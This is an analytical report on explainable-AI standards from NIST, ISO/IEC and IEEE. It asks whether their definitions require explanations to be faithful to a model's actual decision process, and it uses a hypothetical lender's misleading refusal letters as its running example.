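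Drawing on their work advising companies, Burt and Hall reported in *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper* (2020) that major lenders feared spending years and millions of dollars on an explanation technique and then learning that regulators rejected it, that it was inaccurate, or both. They wrote that the accuracy principle came "tantalizingly close" to helping but gave no concrete way to assess an explanation. They suggested methods of their own, such as testing a technique on simulated data whose true drivers the tester already knows. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Comments to NIST on Explainable AI Principles* (2021) suggested adapting research on attacks against explanations into metrics of how misleading an explanation is.

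Other companies wanted NIST to avoid measurement. Microsoft (2020) argued that a metric for explanation accuracy would make sense only in a very narrow context and that universal ones were impractical. PwC warned that many methods are rough approximations and that some firms retrain their models constantly, so any measured accuracy would soon be out of date. USCIB, a US business association, wrote in its *Comments on NIST AI Principles* that it was "critical" that nobody use the principles as metrics for testing and certification.

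Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, doubted that the problem had a solution. They noted that even in a model with few features, estimates of which feature matters can change quickly as the correlations between features change. If a lender refits a logistic regression every year on records in which income and postcode are correlated, the weight may shift from one to the other between years while the predictions barely change. This is a serious obstacle to learning what makes people repay loans, but a smaller one to writing a refusal letter, which only has to be accurate about the weights of the model that refused the applicant. Burt and Hall say that lenders grow uneasy when a consumer's explanation changes after a minor change to the model, but an accurate explanation should change if the model has begun to rely on a different feature.

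The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a think tank, questioned whether explanation accuracy deserved such prominence, arguing that users care more about whether a system is right. It suggested that people might well trust a rain forecaster that is right nine times in ten and explains nothing over one that is right seven times in ten and lists its factors. It relied on the tweet-classification experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues as evidence, and also inferred that it may be difficult to mislead users of a highly accurate system with false explanations. The experiment cannot support that inference because it did not test plausible false explanations.

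That argument is about what earns trust, but explanations have other uses. A refused loan applicant who wants to appeal or improve her chances needs the true reason, no matter how often the lender's model is right about other people. Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, since a system can correctly explain how it reached a wrong decision or misreport how it reached a right one. Haga and Vickers still saw a danger in treating the two separately, because an explanation that closely follows a bad model may give users too much confidence in it.

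### Do people explain themselves any better?

One objection to the accuracy principle is that it holds machines to a standard people cannot meet. Phillips and colleagues provide most of the evidence for this objection themselves, in a chapter where they assess people against the four principles. Psychologists use the term "introspection illusion" for the mistaken belief that looking inward reveals the causes of one's own judgements. People invent reasons for their decisions and inaccurately report which facial features they used to recognise somebody. In studies of choice blindness, researchers secretly swap the option a participant chose for one they had rejected. Many participants fail to notice and go on to give reasons for a choice they never made.

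Having to explain a decision can also make a person's judgement worse. Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that putting a decision into words interferes with skills that have become automatic. People are poor at detecting lies when asked directly whether someone is lying, but can do better on tasks that measure their judgement indirectly. They conclude that human explanations of human decisions are "largely unreliable". NIST's news release announcing the draft referred to an "apparent double standard". It can seem unfair to expect software to give the true reason for refusing a loan when a loan officer may not know her own.

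Several commenters rejected the comparison. IEEE called the literature in the chapter limited and unrepresentative. It said that research on legal practice and expert decision-making shows that people explain their decisions accurately in certain contexts, when they follow certain practices. It added that NIST could define a standard for machine explanations without reference to human limitations. Haga and Vickers saw no justification for the benchmark, since many AI systems are not meant to imitate human decisions. If NIST kept it, they suggested, the better comparison would be with people trained to explain complex subjects, such as teachers and journalists. That would change the subject, however, because the chapter is about whether people report their own reasons correctly, not how clearly they explain the world.

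A better reply is that a lender can run experiments on a model that it cannot run on a person. It can give the model the same file with a different postcode, thousands of times if necessary, and record every intermediate value. It cannot return a loan officer to the moment of her decision to try the same test. People's inability to give true reasons may excuse them from giving any, but it does not excuse a company that could have checked. Choice blindness is also poor support for relaxing the principle, because it shows that a fluent and sincere reason can be false, so an explanation needs to be tested by more than how it sounds.

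Phillips and colleagues offer the human evidence as a baseline, not as an excuse for machines, and suggest that parts of AI systems may turn out to meet society's expectations better than people do. Datta and colleagues still thought the chapter risky because it might encourage people to invent justifications for a model's answer after the fact. They proposed that anyone given an explanation should be able to reach the model's decision independently. This would be a useful check, but the income surrogate would have passed it on every existing record.

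### Can a simple explanation be accurate?

The other main objection is that a useful explanation has to simplify, and a simplification is not strictly accurate. Google gave the example of GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion weights. An explanation that correctly reflected how all those weights interact would be incomprehensible and infeasible to compute for each output. Google argued that meaningful explanations often need "simplification, generalization or analogies", which might fail a literal reading of the principle.

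Phillips and colleagues accept that an explanation may need to leave out detail to suit its audience. They say a neuroscience professor describes the same finding differently to a colleague and to an undergraduate. Their main example is a US National Weather Service alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", in which the first two words explain the instruction. Depending on the metric, they say, this explanation might not count as highly accurate, because it leaves out why forecasters issued the warning. They still think brevity is right here, because a wide audience has to understand the alert and act on it at once.

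The alert "Tornado warning" is incomplete but true, so its brevity does not make it inaccurate. If forecasters issued the same alert because of a flood, it would be just as short but false. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a lack of detail lowers accuracy, which confuses the correctness of what an explanation includes with the completeness of what it covers. A metric that rewarded detail could rank the tornado alert below a long, entirely invented account of a loan refusal.

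Their survey of the literature quotes a better definition from the computer scientist Adrian Weller, who calls explanations faithful if they "accurately convey a true understanding without hiding important details". Weller compares this to the courtroom instruction to tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth, and admits that faithfulness is hard to define precisely. A simplified explanation leaves out some of the truth, but it need not say anything false, and by Weller's standard it cannot hide important details. A refusal letter could omit a feature that moved the score by a hundredth of a point, but not the postcode that decided the case.

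So Google's argument works only against a requirement that explanations reproduce the computation, and "reflects" does not have to mean "reproduces". The theory of causal abstraction, discussed earlier, defines precisely how a short description can be true of a very large network. Analogies are harder to defend, since it is often unclear what they imply about the model and therefore what would make them false.

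The meaningful principle and the accuracy principle conflict when no short, true account of a system is known. For some networks, an engineer may be able to give only a complete account that nobody understands or a simple one that is wrong, and neither satisfies both principles. Readable formulas can have the same problem at a large enough scale, as Haga and Vickers point out with a regression on thousands of features. Phillips and colleagues observe that schools of thought differ over whether meaning or accuracy matters more, and they let the balance depend on the application, the users and the task. A developer under pressure would probably choose the explanation that customers like.

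There are more honest options. Google suggested explaining how the system works in general when nobody can fully explain a particular output, and the final text permits this by extending the explanation principle to processes. Such an explanation gives a refused applicant little information, but it does not mislead her. Rudin (2020) went further, telling NIST that the draft shared the basic fault of most work on explainable AI, because it presumed a black box with some mechanism to explain it instead of starting with an interpretable model. The final report cites her published argument but still gives more space to post-hoc methods than to interpretable models.

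### After the 2021 report

Phillips and colleagues left the measurement of explanation accuracy to later work. They surveyed existing tests without endorsing any. Some only check whether the explanation's predictions match the model's, which Phillips and colleagues had already called insufficient. When the draft appeared, Phillips said in NIST's news release that the right benchmarks for explainability were not yet known.

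The 2021 report had noted the need for a framework for managing AI risks, and NIST published a voluntary one in January 2023, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. This broader document lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its intended purpose. Neither definition says that the representation must be correct, although one of the framework's recommended outcomes is that organisations explain, validate and document their models. The accompanying Playbook, a collection of suggested actions, warns more directly that explanations may not accurately summarise complex systems. It advises organisations to test explanations for properties such as fidelity and consistency,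 but does not set a passing score.

More recent work at NIST addresses documentation. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* describes an outline for a voluntary standard on how organisations document their datasets and models. Good records would help an auditor, but a lender could document its network thoroughly and still send letters that attribute a decision to income when it was based on postcode.

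Those letters would fail NIST's accuracy principle on any sensible reading. An applicant who suspected this could quote the principle to the lender, but the principle does not specify a test, set a minimum score, or require anyone to check the letters.

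## Rationales and justifications in ISO/IEC TS 6254

Refusal letters that fail NIST's accuracy principle may still count as explanations under TS 6254, which defines an explanation as a rationale or justification expressed in a form people can understand. A rationale is what the system based its decision on. A justification is information that would be enough to reach the decision, whether or not the system used it.

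### What the specification is for

ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes approaches to explaining machine learning models and offers guidance on which ones suit which people at each stage of a system's life, from inception to retirement. According to the introduction, it provides a taxonomy and a list of approaches that stakeholders "can use to comply with regulatory requirements". The word "can" makes this an option, not a recommendation, so a lender has no assurance that a method from the list will satisfy a particular law, and ignoring the list breaches nothing.

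After the definitions and a short overview, clause 6 covers what stakeholders such as developers, auditors, regulators and people affected by decisions want from explanations. Clause 7 goes through the life cycle, and clause 8 sorts explanation methods by their properties. Clause 9 describes the methods and takes up about 25 of the 47 pages before the annexes.

Most of ISO/IEC TS 6254 is behind a paywall. The document costs 204 Swiss francs, and the free sample stops early in clause 6, after which only the headings are free to read. Readers who haven't paid can look up what ISO and IEC mean by an explanation, but not how they advise developers to evaluate one. Outside a patent notice in the foreword, the free text contains no "shall", the word ISO and IEC use to state requirements. The paid clauses may contain requirements, but this is unlikely because the document sets out to describe and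 guide.

### From decision process to explanation

ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines 30 terms, many of which build on one another. The table paraphrases the nine that matter most here and applies them to the lender described earlier, whose model rejects everyone with a southern postcode and uses no other information. In that lender's records, southern postcodes and low incomes always occur together.

| Term | Meaning in TS 6254 | At the postcode lender |
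|---|---|---|
| decision process | the steps and criteria by which a system analyses an input and picks a decision | check the postcode; refuse if it is in the south |
| factor | a characteristic that the process considers and that can affect the decision | postcode |
| cause | any type of circumstance that can lead to a decision, including a factor's value or a missing step | a southern postcode |
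| rationale | information, or an analysis of it, on which the system bases decisions | "your postcode is in the south" |
| justification | information, or an analysis of it, that is enough to choose a decision | "your income is low", on a loose reading |
| explanation | a rationale or justification expressed so that people can understand it | a letter giving either reason |
| interpretation | a person's understanding of a rationale or justification | what the applicant takes the reason to be |
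| behavioural accuracy | the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's decisions | perfect for either reason on the existing records |
| simulatability | people's ability to work out the output in their heads from what they are told | high for either reason |

ISO/IEC (2025) had already worded all nine terms this way in a draft dated 3 March 2025, so the last months of review did not change them. The review also did not correct the definition of a decision process, which gives the wrong entry number for "outcomes" and refers readers to "output" instead.

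A rationale for a single decision has to identify one or more causes that affected the system's decision process on that occasion. If a lender's system used an applicant's postcode and ignored her income, "your postcode is in the south" qualifies and "your income is low" does not. The rationale need not be complete. A lender can name one cause out of ten, and the definition doesn't require it to name the biggest. If a network gave income a tiny weight and the postcode a huge one, a letter that mentioned only income would still express a rationale.

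A justification has to be sufficient for the decision. ISO/IEC TS 6254 adds in a note that a justification makes no assumption about which causes affected the system's decision process. For example, the program described earlier stops at the missed payments and never reaches its rule about income. For the applicant with four missed payments, "your income is low" is therefore a justification for the refusal but not a rationale for it.

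The postcode lender is a harder case because its model has no rule about income. The definition does not specify for whom a justification must be sufficient. Low income qualifies if it only has to be sufficient for a sensible lender, but not if it has to be sufficient for the system, since a low income never leads this model to refuse anyone. The definition of "cause" gives the second reading some support, because a justification identifies causes, and a cause is a circumstance that can lead to the decision.

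The looser reading is probably the intended one, because someone who makes no assumption about what affected a decision process would struggle to know what would have been sufficient within it. On the looser reading, all 400 false refusal letters are explanations in the sense of TS 6254. On the strict reading they are not, but a letter that cites income to the applicant with four missed payments still is, even though the program never read her income.

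These definitions settle a question that NIST's accuracy principle leaves open. The counter and the tie-breaker described earlier reach the same answers by different steps, and ISO/IEC treat those steps as part of the decision process. "The program found two warning flags out of three" is therefore a rationale for the counter's refusal, because the counter based its decision on the total. For the tie-breaker, which never computes a total, the same sentence is only a justification. Engineers and regulators can use these two terms to distinguish faithfulness to the computation from faithfulness to the function.

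Other entries fit badly with the decision to count justifications as explanations. ISO/IEC define a local explanation as one that describes how a single prediction "was determined", and a global explanation as one that describes how the model's predictions are determined. A justification describes neither, so, read literally, a justification for refusing one loan is an explanation that is neither local nor global. A post hoc explanation has to come from analysis of the trained model, so a loan officer who makes up a respectable reason without consulting the model may have given an explanation, but not a post hoc one. The committee seems to have had rationales in mind when it wrote these entries.

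### Behavioural accuracy

None of the 30 terms means how well an explanation matches the decision process. The closest is behavioural accuracy, which ISO/IEC define as the "adequacy" between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the decisions the system made. "Adequacy" is an odd choice in English, and probably has the meaning of the French *adéquation*, a close match.

In TS 6254, an outcome is a candidate decision such as "approve" or "refuse". Behavioural accuracy therefore compares only decisions, not the steps behind them. Counting the matches over a set of applicants gives the formula for output fidelity, so the result again depends on which applicants are in the set. The income surrogate would therefore score perfectly on the lender's existing records. The definition specifies no test cases or passing score.

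Justifications do particularly well on this measure. Information sufficient for a decision leads to that decision almost by definition, so any justification for a refusal will pass a check on that refusal alone. A failure can show up only if somebody applies the stated reason to other people, which the recipient of a refusal letter cannot do because she has no access to their files.

Simulatability does not fill the gap. A clerk can easily apply the rule "refuse anyone with two or more flags" in her head, and she will always get the tie-breaker's answer. The rule is simulatable and has perfect behavioural accuracy, but it misdescribes the program. The 2025 definitions include a term for matching a model's predictions but none for correctly describing how the model produces them, although NIST had concluded four years earlier that matching predictions is not enough to make an explanation accurate.

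### The specification's own objectives

According to the overview of ISO/IEC TS 6254, suitable explanations help people, for example, to identify the causes of an incorrect decision, ensure that a decision "was taken for the right reasons", and strengthen confidence in the system. Justifications help only to strengthen confidence.

When the postcode lender incorrectly refuses the well-paid nurse from the south, who would have repaid her loan, one cause is that the model never checks income. ISO/IEC define "cause" broadly enough to include a missing step like this. The lender's staff might justify the refusal by citing her short job history. An engineer who mistakes this justification for the cause will look for a fault in how the model treats job histories, even though the model does not read them.

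The objective about right reasons is harder to reconcile with the definitions, since the same overview states that reasons are rationales or justifications. Only a rationale can be a reason for which a system took a decision. An auditor who receives a justification learns only that a good reason existed, which is a much weaker finding than that the system acted on it. A lender that refuses people by postcode can usually supply such a justification, because low incomes and southern postcodes tend to coincide in its area. A justification can also strengthen confidence in a system whether or not the system deserves it.

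*ISO/IEC CD TS 6254*, a page on the AI Standards Hub, a British site that tracks AI standards, reports that the project's original purpose described the overarching goal of explainability as to "improve" the trustworthiness of AI systems. In the introduction to the published text, the goal is to "evaluate" it. ISO/IEC define trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The change makes the problem more visible, because evaluating a system requires information about it, and a justification assumes nothing about what happened inside the system.

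Some of the objectives in clause 6 call for justifications. ISO/IEC observe that users of AI systems often want to justify their actions to other people, and give the example of a doctor who has to tell a patient about a serious illness. The patient wants to know what evidence there is of the illness, and sound medical grounds answer her question even if the diagnostic software relied on something else. A judge deciding how far to rely on a bail risk score in a particular case needs the rationale instead. So does a biologist looking for new causes of a known illness in a model of health data, though he will also need an experiment, because a model can rely on something that accompanies the illness without causing it.

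ISO/IEC TS 6254 concedes in clause 6.1 that other aims may take priority over faithfulness. It contrasts a developer, who can modify a system and needs to know about its inner workings, with a loan applicant, who is better served by hearing about things she understands and can control. It states that several influential paths often lead from the input to the output, and that an explanation can pick out the ones within her control. Such an explanation "can optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings.

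The argument does not justify the full concession. An explanation that includes only some of the paths that influenced the output is incomplete, but everything in it can be true, so it need not sacrifice faithfulness. The passage does not support citing an income that the model ignored.

Selecting factors that people can control can also mislead them, even when the explanation is true. The applicant with a low income and four missed payments, now scored by the logistic regression, is an example. She cannot undo the missed payments, but she might find a better job, so a letter following the principle in clause 6.1 would tell her about her income. That would be a genuine rationale, since income did lower her score, but acting on it would not get her the loan. The letter would be useful only if it added that a higher income alone won't be enough, and its writer can know that only by testing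 or reading the model.

### What the paid clauses cover

A demand for faithful explanations could still appear later in the document, most likely in clause 7.4.2, "Evaluation of the explainability component", which is about two pages long. Clause 7.4.3 separately covers what explainability contributes to evaluating the system as a whole. The heading of 7.4.2 could refer to testing explanations against the decision process, but it could equally refer to testing behavioural accuracy or surveying user satisfaction.

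Clause 8.2 lists completeness, depth and reasoning path, along with the audience's expertise, under the heading "Properties of explanation needs". Completeness therefore seems to depend on what the audience wants, rather than being required of every explanation. A lender writing a refusal letter would then have to judge how much of the truth the applicant needs.

The balance of methods in clause 9 resembles that in the NIST report, which Rudin criticised for starting from black boxes. The clause devotes about nine pages to post hoc methods, divided into local and global ones, and about seven to inherently interpretable components. A shorter part on empirical analysis includes ablation, which means removing part of a system to see what changes. Later sections explain how the main post hoc methods work and what they reveal.

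The heading of clause 9.5.7, "Rationale generation as auxiliary output", appears to refer to systems that return a written reason together with the decision. By the definitions in clause 3, such a text is a rationale only if it identifies something that affected the decision. A text that merely sounds right is at best a justification. Calling the output a rationale therefore assumes that it meets the definition. Whether language models' accounts of their own answers do so is an empirical question, and the evidence comes later in this report.

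The published contents list gives only the title of Annex C, "Concerns and limitations", but the March 2025 draft lists its parts. They include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, misinterpretation and "Abhor a vacuum", which presumably refers to people's habit of filling gaps in what they are told. A separate part on "excessive persuasion" has entries on who is involved, what persuasive explanations do, and how the audience's expertise matters. The committee was therefore aware of the risk that a good-sounding explanation can make a wrong output more convincing, which experiments on readers have since illustrated. It addressed the risk in an informative annex, which plays no part in determining conformity.

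### The older definition in ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC (2022) had already defined explainability in ISO/IEC 22989, an International Standard on AI terms and concepts. ITI (2022), a trade association for technology companies, restates the definition in its policy principles on transparency, describing explainability as a system's property of expressing the "important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way that people can understand. ITI adds that explainability is meant to answer why the system made its decision, without arguing that the decision was the best one. *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, from the French telecommunications company Orange, gives the same definition.

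TS 6254 takes much of its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989 and cites it in the entries it borrows. The entry for explainability has no such citation because its definition is new. It defines explainability as the property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

| | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | TS 6254 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What people learn | factors that influenced the results | reasons for the behaviour, which may be rationales or justifications |
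| Must the factors be important? | yes | no |
| Who produces the account? | the system | the system, or a person who analyses it |
| Does "low income" qualify at the postcode lender? | no | yes, on the looser reading of "justification" |

Parts of the new definition are improvements. People usually explain a model with separate software, so it makes sense to include accounts that the system itself does not express. Orange suggests that the old definition could extend to a system's behaviour as well as its results, and the new one does. ISO/IEC warn readers that their concept is wider than some existing uses of the word and narrower than others. It includes some methods of analysis and visualisation but excludes transparency and AI literacy.

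The older wording, however, is stricter about truth. A factor that influenced the results is by definition one that the system used, and "important" rules out a letter that mentions only a trivial factor. ITI's gloss also separates explaining a decision from defending it, whereas TS 6254 combines the two again by allowing justifications. The older document also has the higher status, but as a vocabulary it only defines explainability and doesn't require anyone to provide it.

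### Why a committee might admit justifications

The committee's main reason was probably practical. ISO/IEC chose "explainability" as an umbrella term for a catalogue of existing methods, many of which produce accounts that nobody has checked against the model's computation. A definition restricted to proven rationales would have excluded much of what the catalogue was meant to cover. Other definitions are at least as broad. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of the research, reports one that defines explainability as the capability to produce "understandable and meaningful outputs" and does not mention truth.

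Closed systems provide a better argument for accepting justifications. A bank that rents a credit-scoring model over the internet may see only its decisions, and it can't work out the model's steps from those. If the bank is allowed to report only those steps, it can't report anything, whereas a justification gives the applicant something to respond to. But if the supplier lets the bank submit invented applications, the bank can test whether the postcode affects the decision. A rationale only has to name a cause that affected the decision, so closed access does not by itself prevent the bank from giving one. The argument is strongest for an outsider who has only old records and cannot query the model.

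Explanations also allow people to contest decisions. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) mentions people selected for a tax audit or rejected by a university, and the constitutional right to challenge government decisions. People who appeal often want to argue about whether the decision was right, and a justification gives them the grounds on which the other side will defend it. A tribunal that decides the case afresh may have little interest in how a computer reached the decision.

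This works less well when the lender reviews its own refusals. Suppose a letter cites low income, and the applicant proves that the lender misread her payslip. If the letter gave a rationale, she has shown that the refusal depended at least partly on a mistake. If it gave a justification, the lender can concede the mistake and give another sufficient ground, such as a short job history. She can refute one ground after another without ever addressing the actual reason for the refusal.

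The other common argument is that some information should stay secret. ISO/IEC note that disclosing some aspects of a system can violate security, privacy or confidentiality. For example, if a bank told criminals exactly which pattern of transfers had triggered its fraud alarm, they could avoid that pattern. ITI asks governments not to make companies divulge source code, because disclosure could endanger trade secrets and help malicious actors manipulate a system. A justification would let a company give a respectable reason without disclosing the real one.

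But withholding a reason is different from substituting another. The bank can truthfully, if uninformatively, tell a customer that its fraud controls stopped her payment and that it will not disclose the details. ITI also weakens its own case by observing that source code would not show how a system made a decision. If that is right, a company can name the feature that decided a case and still reveal very little of the code.

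### Why the single word causes trouble

One argument against counting justifications as explanations is that readers take them for causes. If a loan refusal letter cites low income, the applicant will assume that low income caused the refusal and plan her next application around it. She has no way to know that the lender is using "explanation" in a sense that makes no assumption about causes.

Discrimination makes the problem more serious. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* lists the detection of hidden discrimination in credit scoring among the purposes of explanation. If a lender's model uses postcodes as a proxy for ethnic origin, many of the people it refuses will also have a low income or a thin credit history, either of which justifies refusal on commercial grounds. Every refusal letter could cite one of these reasons and satisfy the definition in TS 6254, and together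 the letters would hide the discrimination from an investigator.

Researchers who define explainability more strictly ask for two separate tests. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) holds that evaluators should measure how easily users understand an explanation, and must also measure its fidelity, meaning how precisely it describes the internal mechanisms that produced the result. For example, an explanation of a refused loan could show how far debt and income were the most significant factors. The income letter would be easy to understand but would fail the fidelity test. Under TS 6254, it could still be an explanation without anyone testing its fidelity.

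Regulators may also expect something narrower than the specification allows. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, uses "rationale explanation" for an account of the reasons that led to a decision, which is close to the meaning of "rationale" in TS 6254. Whether the outcome meets the criteria the organisation set when designing the system is a separate question in the guidance. A company that relied on TS 6254 as a list of ways to comply could choose a method that produces justifications and send them to people who are entitled to rationales.

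On balance, ISO/IEC were right to define justifications, but they should not have let the word "explanation" cover both justifications and rationales. Doctors, tribunals and outside analysts can all use an account that makes no claim about how the system works, provided everyone knows that it makes none. The freely available text contains no rule that whoever gives an explanation must state which kind it is. Such a rule would have protected readers and left the catalogue intact. It would also be awkward for lenders, since few applicants would be content to hear that the reason in their letter was sufficient for a refusal but may have had nothing to do with theirs.

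### Adoption and comment

These definitions have received little public discussion. On the AI Standards Hub's forum page for the project, one visitor called it among the most relevant standards and warned that a standard is useless unless organisations around the world adopt it, but did not discuss justifications.

National standards bodies have adopted the document unchanged. The Danish Standards Association published *DS/ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025) as "DS-information" on 9 September 2025, within days of the original. BSI's *PD ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025) is the British version. In Sweden, SIS (2026) approved the specification on 16 March 2026. INCITS (2026), the American committee for information technology standards, has adopted it and registered it with the American National Standards Institute.

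Adoption of this kind makes the vocabulary easier to cite in a contract, though it does not oblige anyone to follow the document. If a bank's contract uses that vocabulary and asks for an "explanation" of each refusal, the supplier can meet the requirement with justifications. The bank would do better to ask for a "rationale" and specify how the supplier must show that it is one.

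## IEEE's guide and its planned standard for explainable AI

The IEEE's guide, IEEE 2894, contains no mandatory requirements because it is a guide, so a bank that wants its contracts to require true explanations would gain little by citing it. The guide may still influence which explanation methods developers choose and how they test them.

The project began in China in August 2020, when the online bank WeBank organised the working group's first meeting. China Daily (2020) reported that 21 institutions and companies took part, including Tencent, Huawei and the retailer JD, and that Lixin Fan, a scientist at WeBank, became chairman. The newspaper described the planned document as the first industry standard to solve the black box problem, but the finished guide has a more modest aim.

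### The guide's criteria

The guide costs about 78 euros, and only its abstract, scope and purpose are free to read. According to IEEE SA's abstract, the guide defines explainable AI, describes the types of method and the scenarios that suit each type, and covers performance evaluation. Its scope includes the requirements for "human-understandable explanations" in fields such as healthcare and finance, tools for giving a model "tenable explanations", and "measurable solutions" for evaluating AI systems (IEEE, 2024).

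A tenable explanation is one that somebody can defend against objections. Low income is a tenable ground for refusing a loan, even if the lender's model looked only at the postcode. A tenable explanation is therefore closer to what TS 6254 calls a justification than to a rationale. The choice of "tenable" may just be loose drafting, but the word was already in IEEE's *Draft Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a year before the final guide was published.

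The scope does not mention faithfulness. It lists availability, resiliency, accuracy, safety, security and privacy as properties to evaluate, and all of these describe the AI system rather than its explanations. "Accuracy" here most naturally means how often the system is right. A lender could score well on all six and still send out false reasons for its decisions. The list begins with "such as", so it is not exhaustive.

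*MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) compares the guide with the paper's own scheme for managing the quality of high-risk AI, quoting the guide by page. The paper reports that the body of the guide goes further, dividing evaluation metrics into qualitative, quantitative, subjective and objective ones and explicitly including fidelity. It does not reproduce the guide's definition of fidelity, which matters because the income surrogate would pass if the guide means output fidelity.

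Another of the guide's measures is sensitivity, or how much a small change to the input changes the explanation. Low sensitivity is not evidence that an explanation is true, since a lender that tells everyone the reason is "low income" has a perfectly stable explanation. A faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly. If an applicant moves across the street into a northern postcode, the postcode lender will approve her instead of refusing her, and the reason it gives should change too, even though almost nothing else about her has changed.

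According to Elia and colleagues, the guide organises explainability around content (what to explain), communication (how to explain it) and stakeholders (whom to explain it to). It has no separate heading for whether the explanation is true. The guide also divides the work into stages before, during and after modelling. In the last stage, when developers apply post-hoc methods, customers and people affected by the system help evaluate the choice of explanation. They can judge whether an explanation is clear, but the experiments on readers suggest that they will rarely notice when a plausible explanation is false.

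The guide's measures of transparency are more closely related to the model's computation. They include decomposability, or whether people can understand a system's individual components, and algorithmic transparency, or how particular combinations of inputs produce particular outputs. An auditor who understood every component of the tie-breaker would know that it never counts flags. Elia and colleagues do not consider these measures directly related to explainability. A large neural network would probably do badly on them.

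### A standard that would grade systems

P2976 would be stricter. Its 2021 authorisation from IEEE SA describes mandatory and optional requirements that an AI method or system must satisfy "to be recognized as explainable". The standard would also define two grades, "partially explainable" and "fully or strongly explainable". According to the authorisation, the motive is commercial, because many products are marketed as explainable and no standard offers a uniform way to classify them.

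The original plan was also meant to make it easier to move AI systems from one implementation to another, so the standard would have included an XML schema, a machine-readable template that specifies what a data file must contain. About 20 people were to develop the standard, send a draft to ballot in January 2024 and finish that July. The authorisation cites NIST's draft principles as related work, but calls them "less technical" and more concerned with ethics and "the human side". It does not mention NIST's requirement that explanations be accurate, the part of the draft most relevant to deciding what counts as explainable.

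The working group missed those dates. When the IEEE SA board renewed the project in November 2025, it dropped "Clarity and Interoperability" from the title. The scope in IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* no longer mentions the XML schema, but is otherwise the same. Removing the schema probably does not make explanations less faithful, because software can use a schema to check that a file has a non-empty "reason" field, but not that the reason is true.

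As of June 2026, IEEE still listed P2976 as an active project, with no published standard. The working group's page, IEEE's *P2976 XAI*, still showed the old title and the schema. The group's IEEE calendar had no upcoming events in late April 2026, though a group can work without advertising its meetings. If the recommended extension stands, the group has until the end of 2027.

### What a grade would have to measure

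The scope does not specify what is partial about a "partially explainable" system. Suppose two lenders each refuse 1,000 applicants. One gives true reasons to 600 of them and tells the other 400 that it cannot explain its decision. The other gives reasons to all 1,000, but 400 of the reasons are false. Each lender has truthfully explained 60 percent of its refusals. A grade based on how many applicants received reasons would favour the second lender, although its applicants cannot tell whether the reasons they received are true. A grade based on faithfulness would have to penalise a false reason more heavily than an admission that no reason is available.

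The partial grade could require an explanation to match a model's function, and the strong grade could require it to match the model's computation as well. For the partial grade, a tester would change the features that the explanation cites, and some that it does not, and check that the decisions respond as the explanation implies, for both recorded and invented applicants. For the strong grade, the tester would also intervene inside the program, as in the causal abstraction test. With the explanation "two warning flags out of three", the tie-breaker could then receive a partial grade, but only the counter would deserve a strong one.

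Leue and colleagues would be stricter. Their definition of an explanation requires "provably correct" information, which the system must be able to deduce from provably correct models of itself and its context. They also want evidence that the explanation measurably helps its audience. They think proof is achievable for the system itself because engineers build systems from models, but they concede that models of the context are always idealised. This may work for the smart coffee machine in their running example. But nobody designs the decision rules of a neural network, so a lender that uses one usually has no compact, proven model from which to deduce its reasons. Under their definition, many opaque systems would earn no grade. This would be consistent, but a committee that wants companies to adopt its standard is unlikely to be this strict.

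An explanation's form would be far easier to grade. An assessor could check that every decision comes with a reason that is in plain language and that users find relevant. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) shows how badly such a grade could mislead. In a benchmark of 41 scenarios, one existing method's answers to "why" questions scored 0.90 for informativeness, 1.00 for relevance and 0.99 for fluency, but only 0.08 for faithfulness. The faithfulness score measured how well an evaluator could use an explanation to predict the model's behaviour in situations the evaluator had not seen. It did not measure the share of statements that were true or test the model's computation.

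Asking for a faithfulness metric would not be enough either. Many such metrics alter the input step by step and record how the output changes. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) points out that these metrics have at least three adjustable settings, often more, and investigates how people can manipulate the results. A vendor free to choose the settings could try several and report the best score. P2976 would have to fix the settings or leave the choice to an independent tester.

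How a metric combines its parts also matters. Elia and colleagues propose a score for explanations from LIME and from SHAP, another tool that rates the importance of each input feature. The tester trains one model on scrambled labels and leaves another untrained, then checks whether the tool's explanations change for each. The tool gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The tester then multiplies this by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how stable the explanations are across slightly different data. Elia and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a result above 0.8 is good.

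The score therefore measures only stability for any tool that passes the checks. The checks catch a tool whose explanations don't depend on the model, but not one that consistently names the wrong feature. A tool that always named income for the postcode lender's model, and something else for the scrambled and untrained models, would score 1. If P2976 adopted such a score, that tool could earn a strong grade.

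### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE already has a standard with graded levels, though it covers transparency more broadly. IEEE (2022) published IEEE 7001-2021, *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, in March 2022 and offers it for free. It applies to software as well as robots. Its stated principle is that it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did (IEEE).

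The standard sets levels for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes them as running from "minimally acceptable to stringent". *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the drafters, gives shortened versions of the draft levels for robots, paraphrased here for two of the groups.

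| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | a manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | a recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
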